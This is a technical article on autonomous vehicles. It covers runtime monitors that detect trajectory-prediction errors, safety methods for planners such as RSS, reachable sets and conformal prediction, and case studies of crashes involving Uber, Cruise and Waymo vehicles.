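Prediction errors also grow in ordinary driving, for instance when a car leaves a quiet road for a busy junction. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that errors on the same three datasets fall into a low-error and a high-error group, which they call modes. The high-error mode accounted for 6% to 42% of readings, depending on the dataset and predictor. Any single detection threshold is therefore a compromise between the two modes.

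Their mode-aware monitor assigns each new error to the mode that more probably produced it and compares it with that mode's normal errors. Each mode has its own running total and its own threshold h, which the monitor keeps adjusting towards

h = (2 / d²) × ln((1 − β) / α)

Here α is the target rate of false alarms, β is the target rate of missed shifts, and d is a tuning constant times the spread of the last 50 errors in that mode. A wider spread lowers the threshold, but a given rise in error is also weaker evidence of a shift when normal errors vary a lot.

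If the normal mean in the high-error mode were 1.5 metres, the last three errors in the worked example would leave S at zero. That result is correct if the car has just reached a busy junction. But the monitor infers the mode from the error alone, so it could also classify a real shift on a quiet road as ordinary difficult traffic.

When the modes switched in a way that resembles real driving, the mode-aware monitor had an average delay of 11.2 readings, compared with 18.7 for a single threshold. The average time to a false alarm rose from about 1,200 to 2,240 readings. At ten readings a second, that would still be a false alarm roughly every four minutes.

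The follow-up monitor in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) also accounts for the order of the errors. It pairs each error with the one before it, groups the readings into blocks of 50 and measures how far each block's pairs differ from those in familiar driving. It then adds up these differences, minus an offset, as CUSUM does. The alarm can therefore respond if errors start switching between the modes more often, even if their typical size stays the same.

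| Monitor | Test data | What counted as a shift | AUROC | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-model ensembles | Shifts | New cities and weather | 51–52% | Needs no future data |
| Gradient score | Shifts | New cities and weather | 71% | Needs no future data |
| Gradient score | Argoverse | Manoeuvres removed from training | 70–79% | Needs no future data |
| Gradient score | Driving simulator | Run ends in a collision | 96–99.9% | Scored 1 second before impact |
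| Single-threshold CUSUM | ApolloScape, NGSIM, nuScenes | Altered tracks | 87–89% | 3–8 readings late (ApolloScape) |
| Mode-aware CUSUM | Same three | Altered tracks | 93–95% | 8–12 readings late |
| Block monitor | Same three | Altered tracks | 84–93% | About 17 readings late |

These results can't be used to rank the monitors, because the shifts and false-alarm settings differ. The mode-aware monitor scored 93–95% in the 2025 paper but 77–88% in the 2026 one. The block monitor's delay is also hard to reconcile with its published procedure, which checks for an alarm only once every 50 readings. The paper mentions sliding-window updates when it discusses how much computation the monitor needs, and these might explain the difference.

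In all the CUSUM tests, researchers created artificial shifts by slightly moving a vehicle's recorded positions to make the forecast worse. In the 2026 paper, the changes averaged half a metre and raised the mean error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. Guo and Su compare these changes to the effects of sensor failures or snow, but real shifts may look different.

Both predictors in these tests also output a single path. If a predictor outputs several candidate paths, a developer has to choose which error to monitor. In the earlier example, the most probable candidate was 9 metres off, but a monitor that used only the closest candidate would have measured almost no error.

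### What the guarantees assume

CUSUM is appealing because its delay and false alarm rate have proven limits. If the threshold is ln(1/α), the rate of false alarms is at most α per reading. The worst-case average delay is then roughly ln(1/α) / D, where D is the average evidence that each reading adds after the shift. In Guo and colleagues' ApolloScape test, D was 1.98 when the monitor was given the distributions from before and after the shift. At that value, reducing the allowed rate from one false alarm per 1,000 readings to one per million only doubles the delay, from about 3.5 readings to about 7.

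This result assumes that both distributions are known, that successive errors are independent and that the shift lasts. Independence is doubtful on the road because two six-frame forecasts made one frame apart share five frames, so their errors will usually be similar. One unexpected manoeuvre can raise several readings in a row and cause more false alarms than the formula allows.

Guo and Su (2026) relax this assumption by letting the current mode depend on the previous one, but they still assume that errors within a mode are independent and that the shift is larger than the offset. They prove that the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, but a developer would still have to measure how many hours of driving that means for a particular vehicle.

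All these guarantees depend on an accurate estimate of the predictor's normal errors. The 2026 monitor estimates them from the predictor's training data, on which predictors usually make smaller errors than on new recordings. It could therefore flag ordinary driving as a distribution shift.

### When the error arrives too late

The vehicle can't measure the full error of a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed. Guo and colleagues tested forecasts of 6 to 25 frames. The vehicle would have to wait six seconds to fully check their 12-frame forecasts for nuScenes, which has two frames a second.

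Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when the waiting car, 25 metres ahead, starts to turn across its lane. As calculated earlier, the ego vehicle must start braking at 6 m/s² within about 0.4 seconds to avoid a crash. If the monitor checks only the first half-second of each forecast and takes a reading every half-second, the third reading comes after 1.5 seconds. By then the ego vehicle has covered 22.5 of the 25 metres.

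Faster readings would not solve this. If a car accelerates from rest at 2 m/s², a forecast that it will stay put is off by only 16 centimetres after 0.4 seconds, well below the normal mean error of 0.5 metres in the worked example. The error becomes clear only once the car has moved further, and by then the automated vehicle's sensors can detect the movement directly.

Error monitors are better suited to shifts that last, such as snow or a city with different driving habits. Harmless forecast errors at several junctions might trigger the alarm before a failure that matters, but only if they come close enough together. In the worked example, each normal reading of 0.5 metres lowers S by 0.25, so six of them would bring S from 1.5 back to zero. Errors at widely spaced junctions might never add up to an alarm. The CUSUM studies also follow one chosen road user at a time, so they don't show how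 well a monitor could combine errors from many.

A monitor can also check a predicted scene before it happens. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one for an autonomous ship that simulates the ship's next state and checks whether that state would be unfamiliar. This gives an earlier warning, but the warning depends on the simulation being accurate. If the simulation kept the waiting car still, the monitor would find nothing unusual.

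### Missed shifts and false alarms

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more shifts but raises more false alarms, which matter most when shifts are rare. When set to catch 95% of shifts, Guo and Su's block monitor wrongly flagged 24% of normal cases on motorways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense city traffic.

Suppose the motorway version checks 100,000 stretches of driving and an illustrative 1 in 1,000 contains a shift. The monitor would catch 95 of the 100 shifts, but it would also flag 24% of the other 99,900 stretches, producing 23,976 false alarms. Of its 24,071 alarms, 95 would be correct, or about 0.4%. For half the alarms to be correct at this rate of shifts, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,050 normal stretches, around 250 times fewer than it does.

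A larger share of the alarms would be correct if shifts were more common. If 1 in 10 stretches contained a shift, as might happen just after a fleet enters a new city, about 31% of the alarms would be correct.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common shifts are. In the 2025 tests, Guo and Su's mode-aware monitor had AUROCs of 93% and 95% for the two predictors. Its average precision (the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds) was only 11% and 20%. That was still about twice the precision of the single-threshold version.

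The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. Slowing down slightly does little harm, but a vehicle that stopped in traffic every few minutes would be dangerous and useless as transport. A developer could use a low threshold for mild responses and a higher one for stopping. Guo and colleagues propose tiered alarms of this kind as future work.

### Unusual scenes and wrong forecasts

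Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would raise alarms in some scenes that the planner can handle. In Filos and colleagues' CARNOVEL tests, none of the planners had been trained on hills, but the one that averaged its models' scores for each plan completed 97.5% of the hill runs. Stopping at every hill would therefore have prevented very few failures.

A predictor can also fail in a scene that looks ordinary. Guo and Su plotted the errors on one drive alongside the number of road users, their speeds and the local map. When the errors switched between the low and high modes, these showed almost no visible change. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar scenes could easily miss such a switch. An error monitor could detect it, but only after some of the forecasts had been wrong.

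## What can keep the vehicle safe when a prediction is wrong?

Runtime monitors miss some wrong forecasts and detect others too late, so engineers also design planners to limit the harm a wrong forecast can do. A planner can keep distances that don't depend on the forecast, add a margin based on past errors, switch to simpler software, or make sure the vehicle can always stop. These measures tend to make the vehicle slower or more hesitant. They also rely on assumptions about things like how hard the car ahead can brake or whether new forecast errors will resemble old ones.

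### A following distance without a forecast

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems. For a vehicle following another in the same direction, the minimum gap is

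d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear and front vehicles.
- ρ: the rear vehicle's response time.
- a: the most that the rear vehicle may accelerate during that time.
- b_min: the least braking that the rear vehicle applies afterwards.
- b_max: the hardest braking that it expects from the front vehicle.

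The first three terms give the distance the rear vehicle needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front vehicle covers while stopping. Suppose both travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The gap must then be at least 7.5 + 0.25 + 21.3 − 14.1, or about 15 metres, even if a predictor gives a 99% chance that the car ahead will keep its speed.

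If the gap becomes too short, the rear vehicle has to brake at a rate of at least b_min after its response time, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a vehicle which does this never hits the car ahead, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. When several cars are nearby, the software calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the same result for motion along the lane using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

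The proof no longer applies if the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s². It would then stop in 2.8 metres less than the formula assumes. An ego vehicle that accelerated during its response time would hit it at about 5.8 m/s (21 km/h), while one that held its speed would stop 2 centimetres short of it. A higher b_max makes this less likely but lengthens the required gap. With no limit on the front car's braking, the ego vehicle would need a gap of 29 metres, as if the car ahead were already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such gaps would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and want regulators to set the values.

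RSS is meant to ensure that the vehicle never causes a crash, but the vehicle can still be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't protect itself from all of them. The vehicle does have to avoid a crash caused by someone else if it can do so without causing another. Mobileye's web page *responsibility sensitive safety* gives the example of swerving into the next lane when an object suddenly appears, even if this breaks a rule about lane lines. But to know that the next lane will stay free, the vehicle again has to predict or assume what the people in it will do.

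### Preparing for every possible movement

A stricter check covers everything road users could physically do, not only "reasonable" behaviour. The software calculates each road user's reachable set, which is all the positions they could occupy at a given time, and accepts only plans that stay clear of it.

These sets grow quickly. A car travelling at 14 m/s that can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s² could be anywhere within a 5.5-metre stretch of road after one second. After two seconds the stretch is 22 metres long, and after three it is 43 metres, even before allowing for steering.

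Suppose the front of the car waiting at the junction is 2 metres from the ego vehicle's lane and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². It could enter the lane within 1.15 seconds. The ego vehicle, travelling at 14 m/s with a response time of 0.5 seconds, needs 23.3 metres to stop at 6 m/s². If it is 5 metres long, it can clear the 10-metre crossing zone in 1.15 seconds only if it is already within about 1 metre of the zone. The ego vehicle therefore has to begin its stop 23.3 metres away, although it has right of way and the other driver will probably wait. Once it slows down, it needs longer to clear the zone, so it comes to a complete stop.

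Engineers can shrink the reachable set by assuming that others obey certain traffic rules, for instance that a turning driver yields. The ego vehicle can then keep going, but it is unprotected against a driver who breaks that rule. Engineers choosing between RSS and reachable sets are therefore partly deciding which violations the vehicle should prepare for.

### A margin based on past errors

Conformal prediction uses past forecast errors to calculate a radius around each forecast that should contain the road user's true position with a chosen probability. For a 95% radius, the procedure could be:

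1. Take 99 recorded tracks that the predictor did not train on, forecast each one, and measure the error one second ahead.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Pick the error at position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose it is 1.2 metres.
4. Keep the ego vehicle at least 1.2 metres, plus a safety distance, from each new one-second forecast.

If the new error comes from the same distribution as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th error. This holds for any predictor, although a poor one will have a large radius.

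*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) builds these radii into a planner. To keep the total chance of failure over a drive below 5%, it divides that 5% among the time steps. With 30 steps, each radius may fail only 0.17% of the time. In a test with 1,500 calibration tracks, the formula therefore sets each radius to the second-largest error, so the margin depends on one or two extreme cases.

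In a CARLA simulation of a junction with four pedestrians, the planner broke the safety constraint in 1 of 100 runs, within the permitted five. This result is encouraging, but the proof doesn't guarantee it because the tested version differed from the one the proof covers. The tested version used the smallest radius found for each forecast length, calculated the radii for 30 steps although the drive had 60, and let the planner breach a margin, with a penalty, when no other plan was available. The pedestrians also came from the same simulated population as the calibration data.

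### When the errors change

The 95% guarantee does not hold under distribution shift. Suppose the ego vehicle moves to a city where 12 of every 100 forecasts are off by more than the 1.2-metre radius. The radius then covers the true position only 88% of the time, and nothing in the calculation shows the drop.

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the radius as new errors come in. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use the update rule

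δ_next = δ_now + γ(δ − e)

where δ is the target failure rate, δ_now is the rate currently used to pick the radius, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and e is 1 if the last error exceeded its radius and 0 otherwise. With δ = 5% and γ = 0.02, one miss lowers the rate from 5% to 3.1%. In the example with 99 errors, the radius moves from the 95th error to the 97th. A second miss moves it to the largest error. Each success raises the rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so it takes 19 successes to undo one miss.

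This restores the guarantee only on average over time. With the same numbers, the probability that the radius holds, averaged over 100 steps, is at least 91.5%, and this bound rises towards 95% on longer drives. The bound allows up to 8.5 misses per 100 steps, which could all fall in the second when a car turns across the lane. The guarantee also covers only forecasts one step ahead, and the radius for longer forecasts reacts with the same delay as an error monitor.

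Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone avoiding a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting. At a target failure rate of 5%, the drone avoided the frisbee every time the planner found a plan, and passed much closer to it than drones using two other methods. But the planner found a plan in only 80.9% of runs, compared with 90.3% and 97.6% for the other methods. The team attributes the lower rate to sudden changes in the radius when it adapts too fast. A vehicle in traffic would need a fallback for when the planner finds no plan.

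*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to guarantee safety over the whole drive instead of on average. Software measures a feature of the current conditions, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces artificial forecast errors for those conditions. The software then calculates a radius from these errors and adds a margin in case real errors differ. For example, if a real error can exceed its artificial counterpart by at most 0.4 metres, a 1.2-metre radius has to grow to 1.6 metres.

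The tests used ten simulated environments, each with two obstacles moving at up to about 1 m/s, and aimed for 90% coverage. When the planner chose its whole path at the start, a fixed radius led to frequent violations, and using artificial errors without the extra margin still led to some. The versions with the margin reached the target in all ten environments and almost never broke the safety constraint. Updating the plan during the drive also reduced collisions, even when the radius failed more often than intended.

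Four of the five environments that were new to the generative model lay between environments it had trained on, so the test provides little evidence about conditions outside the training range. The developers also have to estimate how far the artificial errors might be from the real ones, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge is impossible without any prior knowledge. With 500 to 1,000 artificial errors, each planning step took up to half a second, while the simulation's time step was an eighth of a second.

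A margin can also change the behaviour it is meant to cover. If a larger radius makes the ego vehicle keep further back, pedestrians may start crossing in front of it, and the earlier prediction errors no longer represent how they behave. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. Their method repeatedly recalculates the radius after people have responded to the vehicle's new behaviour, and they give conditions under which this process converges. Lindemann and colleagues' original proof assumes that the vehicle's actions do not affect others.

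### Simpler software and disagreeing models

A simple predictor can sometimes beat a learned one in unfamiliar scenes. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines MTR, a learned predictor, with one that assumes constant velocity, and trains a second network to choose between them. During training, this network compares both predictors' paths with the true one. The training data include MTR's poor early forecasts as well as its later, better ones, which helps the network learn to recognise bad forecasts.

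Li and colleagues trained the system on one dataset, Waymo or Argoverse, and tested it on the other. They report that it beat each predictor used alone, especially in longer forecasts and when much of the test data was unfamiliar. The test compared forecasts with recordings, so it doesn't show whether a vehicle would drive more safely. Switching to a constant-velocity model could even make things worse at the junction, because that model always forecasts that a stationary car will stay still.

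The vehicle could also switch to a rule-based planner or use rules to check a learned planner's proposals. Such checks helped PLUTO in the work zones. But switching to a planner as hesitant as PDM-Closed may only replace a risk of collision with a risk of blocking the road.

A planner that uses several models can avoid deciding which one is right by choosing the plan with the best worst-case score across them. Filos and colleagues tried this rule in CARNOVEL, and it doubled the success rate in roundabouts. Suppose three models give the plan "continue" log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −5, and "slow down" −2.5, −2.5 and −3. The average favours continuing (−2.3 against −2.7), but the worst case favours slowing down (−3 against −5), so a single model can change the decision.

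However, these likelihoods don't measure how bad the outcome would be, and models trained on the same recordings can fail in the same situations. A contingency planner prepares for several forecasts of the same traffic, but it too works only if one of those forecasts includes the dangerous path.

### Keeping a stop available

In fallback planning, the software calculates both the intended path and a fallback that branches off from it and ends in a standstill. It does this at every step, and the vehicle drives the next stretch only if a fallback is available from the end of it. If the software fails to find a new plan, the vehicle follows the existing fallback. A fallback would also give the drone something to do when its planner finds no solution, and Dixit and colleagues suggest backup controllers for that purpose.

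The fallback can fail if the assumptions behind it are wrong. If the software checks it against the most probable forecast, and that forecast has the waiting car staying put, the fallback may cross the car's path if the car turns. Checking against the car's full reachable set would prevent this, but as in the earlier example, the ego vehicle would have to brake for a driver who is only waiting. A compromise is to drive more slowly, since slowing from 14 m/s to 7 cuts the distance needed to respond and stop from 23.3 metres to 7.6.

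### When stopping creates a new hazard

Stopping at the end of a fallback can serve as the minimal risk condition, but the remaining risk depends on where and how the vehicle stops. Stopping is clearly right when the path ahead is blocked or when a sensor failure leaves the vehicle unable to detect what is ahead. Stopping only because a scene looks unfamiliar may create a larger danger than it avoids.

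Hard braking endangers the people behind. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes from 15 m/s at 8 m/s², and the driver behind, at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs a gap of about 27 metres to avoid a crash. If the ego vehicle brakes at only 3 m/s², a gap of 7 metres is enough, but the ego vehicle then takes 37.5 metres to stop instead of 14. Gentle braking is safer when the software is merely uncertain, but it may be too slow when a car is already turning across the lane.

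Once the vehicle has stopped, the speed of other traffic matters most. With the same response time and braking, a driver at 14 m/s needs about 37 metres to stop behind it, and one at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 120 metres. If a bend or a lorry hides the stationary vehicle until the faster driver is 100 metres away, that driver hits it at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). Stopping in the lane may therefore be acceptable on a slow, well-lit street but very dangerous on a motorway.

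Pulling over gets the vehicle out of the traffic lane, but it requires working steering, free space at the roadside and often a lane change. The planner also has to forecast what nearby cyclists and drivers will do, possibly with the same predictor that made the wrong prediction. On a motorway with a clear hard shoulder, the manoeuvre is probably worth the risk. In a city, the space beside the lane may contain a cycle path, a bus stop or someone getting out of a parked car. After a collision, the vehicle should not move until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath or in front of it. In 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

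The plan has to include a good stopping place before anything goes wrong. If the ego vehicle is about to enter a tunnel or cross a railway, the fallback could end before or beyond it. Continuing slowly to such a place may be safer than stopping at once, provided the software can still detect obstacles and steer.

### Training for rare situations

Developers can also try to make wrong predictions less common. They can search recordings for rare scenes, generate new scenes, or train a planner in simulation. Navarro and colleagues note that research groups usually test these remedies on different kinds of distribution shift, which makes the remedies hard to compare. ControlledShifts offers a common test, but its main results compare standard predictors rather than remedies.

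Training on mined scenes most clearly helps with later scenes of the same kind. PlanTF, for example, improved after training on work zones but stayed far behind PDM-Closed. SafeShift's changes to training also reduced forecast collisions in scenes riskier than any in training, but increased displacement errors. The evidence for generated scenes is weaker, since they barely helped AutoBot on nuScenes.

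CaRL's results in new cities suggest that the benefits of reinforcement learning can carry over to unfamiliar streets, but this evidence comes from a single planner. CarPlanner, the reinforcement-learning planner that Zhang and colleagues tested on nuPlan, receives rewards for staying close to the recorded driver's path, avoiding collisions and remaining on the road. The reward for copying the driver makes training more efficient by narrowing the range of actions the planner tries, but it may also mean less training in situations where the right response is very different from the recorded one.

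CarPlanner's training also uses a learned predictor to generate the movements of other traffic, and those movements do not change when the ego vehicle does something unexpected. If the predictor leaves out the turning car, the planner gets no practice at avoiding it.

A more realistic simulator would reduce these problems, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it is as hard to show that a simulator is accurate as to show that the planner is safe. A simulator may predict one planner's crash rate correctly and another's wrongly, because a new planner can make an odd manoeuvre that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the planner's behaviour, so developers would have to recheck the simulator as training goes on.

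## Which crashes have been traced to a wrong prediction or plan?

Companies running driverless taxis have acknowledged that their software wrongly predicted another vehicle's movement in at least five collisions between 2022 and 2025. Prediction also failed before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, although investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The Tempe crash is the only one of these with a public second-by-second record of what the software predicted.

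Most of the evidence on the others comes from recall filings. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect, including one in driving software, must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Driverless-taxi companies own their fleets, so a recall usually records a software update, which the company has often already installed. The number recalled includes every vehicle or system that ran the software, whether or not it made the error.

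| Crash | What went wrong | Number recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | Classification kept changing, forecasts ignored earlier movement, braking came too late | – |
| Cruise, San Francisco, June 2022 | Forecast that an oncoming car would turn; it went straight on | 80 |
| Cruise, San Francisco, March 2023 | Forecast that a bus would keep moving; it slowed | 300 |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Misjudged a collision with a pedestrian, then pulled over | 950 |
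| Waymo, Phoenix, December 2023 (two collisions) | Wrong forecast for a towed pickup truck | 444 |
| Zoox, Las Vegas, April 2025 | Forecast that a car would pull out; it stopped | 270 |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | No fault established by March 2026 | – |

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a street, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

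Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then forecast the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It gave an object classified as "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software restarted the forecast without the object's earlier positions.

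| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Forecast or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path forecast |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
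| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; software recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator starts to steer |

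The sensors detected the woman for 5.6 seconds, but the software had no usable record of her movement. A few consecutive positions would have been enough to estimate her walking speed and direction, which is all a constant-velocity forecast needs.

The software also predicted her path wrongly while its classification was stable. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as a bicycle but still expected her to travel along the neighbouring lane. It evidently gave more weight to the goal it had assigned her than to a second of sideways movement. Classifying her correctly might not have been enough either, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed speed, and only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

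The situation was a common one. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators met jaywalking pedestrians on the road and were trained to expect them. Uber allowed the software to drive on that street, in the dark and in dry weather. The NTSB describes the missing goal and the discarded history as features of the design, so the crash is weak evidence about how learned predictors perform on unfamiliar roads. It does show that engineers' assumptions, like training recordings, can leave out a common manoeuvre.

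### The second before braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

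After that second, the software braked at its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking could have made the impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would have helped little. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17.5 mph. But if braking could build up at only 5 m/s³, it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the SUV would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With those changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

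The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory system on, and found that it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 variations the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged a similar crossing with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

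### The operator's part

Uber relied on the operator to handle this kind of emergency. She spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records show her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it.

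An attentive operator would probably have had time to act. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 74 metres away and the woman was entering the left through lane. According to the NTSB, an operator who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped before reaching her. The agency attributes the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely when it rarely fails.

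Uber had also made the operator's job more difficult and easier to neglect. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras faced the operators, but Uber rarely checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Through the few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

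The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. It is reasonable to call this a prediction crash when describing the software, but that description leaves out several safeguards that failed, each of which could have saved the woman's life.

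Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. This version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed and accounted for jaywalking, so the simulation can't show which change mattered most.

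### A forecast based on the wrong lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise taxi was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software forecast that this car would turn right, into the taxi's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The other car then left its lane, went straight and hit the taxi's right rear side. The crash injured two people (Shepardson, *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*, 2022).

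The lane was a natural clue to where the car would go, and Cruise considers the forecast reasonable, but the car's speed suggested it would go straight. Taking a bend with a radius of 15 metres at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) requires a sideways acceleration of 17.9² / 15, or about 21 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would have had to slow down sharply before turning. A predictor that gave more weight to speed could reasonably have kept "straight on" as a serious possibility.

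The planner made the error worse by stopping in the junction, which was safe if the car turned right but left the taxi exposed if the car went straight. A contingency planner could have checked the stop against both paths, though there may have been no manoeuvre that was safe for both. Cruise says the software had to choose between two risks and picked the one that seemed less likely to end in a serious collision. The company also concluded that its updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash.

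The police found the other driver most at fault, but this doesn't make the forecast right, because a planner has to cope with speeding drivers in the wrong lane. Cruise temporarily stopped its driverless cars from making such turns and reduced the area in which they operated. It said this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 1 in 22,000 turns to 1 in 5 million.

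### The hidden half of a bus

The second Cruise crash involved a more basic task, following a bus. On 23 March 2023, a bendy bus pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the forecast failed:

1. The software detected both the front and rear sections of the bus.
2. As the bus moved into the taxi's lane, the rear section hid the front one.
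3. The bus slowed down. The software continued to assume that the hidden front section was moving forward.
4. Because the two sections are joined, it forecast that the rear section would keep moving too.
5. The taxi braked too late and ran into the back of the bus.

The impact speed was about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the taxi and no injuries.

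The software based its forecast for the bus section right in front of the taxi on an outdated assumption about the hidden section. Remembering hidden objects is still necessary, because a vehicle that forgot every cyclist who passed behind a van would be dangerous. A following-distance rule such as RSS could have acted as a check, but only if it used the rear section's directly measured speed instead of the speed assumed for the whole bus.

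Cruise traced the fault to software released on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, and updated all affected vehicles two days after the crash. Because an update can introduce a fault, a fleet's earlier safe driving does not prove that the current version can handle the same traffic.

### The pickup truck that two Waymos hit

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup that was angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong forecast of the pickup's movement. Neither Waymo had passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

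A vehicle's orientation is normally a good guide to where it is going, but this pickup's orientation was misleading. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* adds that the fault could occur if the towed vehicle's rearmost axle was steered to one side, so that the vehicle stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck.

A predictor that assumes a vehicle moves along its own long axis could misplace the pickup by more than the width of a lane. If the pickup travels at 10 m/s with its axis 10 degrees off the direction of travel, the three-second forecast is wrong by 30 × sin 10°, or 5.2 metres, to one side. A planner could then treat the lane ahead as about to clear. The angle and speed are illustrative, and Waymo has not published the forecast path.

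This case is a better example of distribution shift than Tempe, because badly towed, backward-facing pickups must be rare in any set of recordings. A runtime monitor might also have caught the errors, since the pickup stayed at its odd angle and the forecasts may have been wrong repeatedly before each collision. Whether an alarm would have come in time depends on how long each Waymo had been behind the truck.

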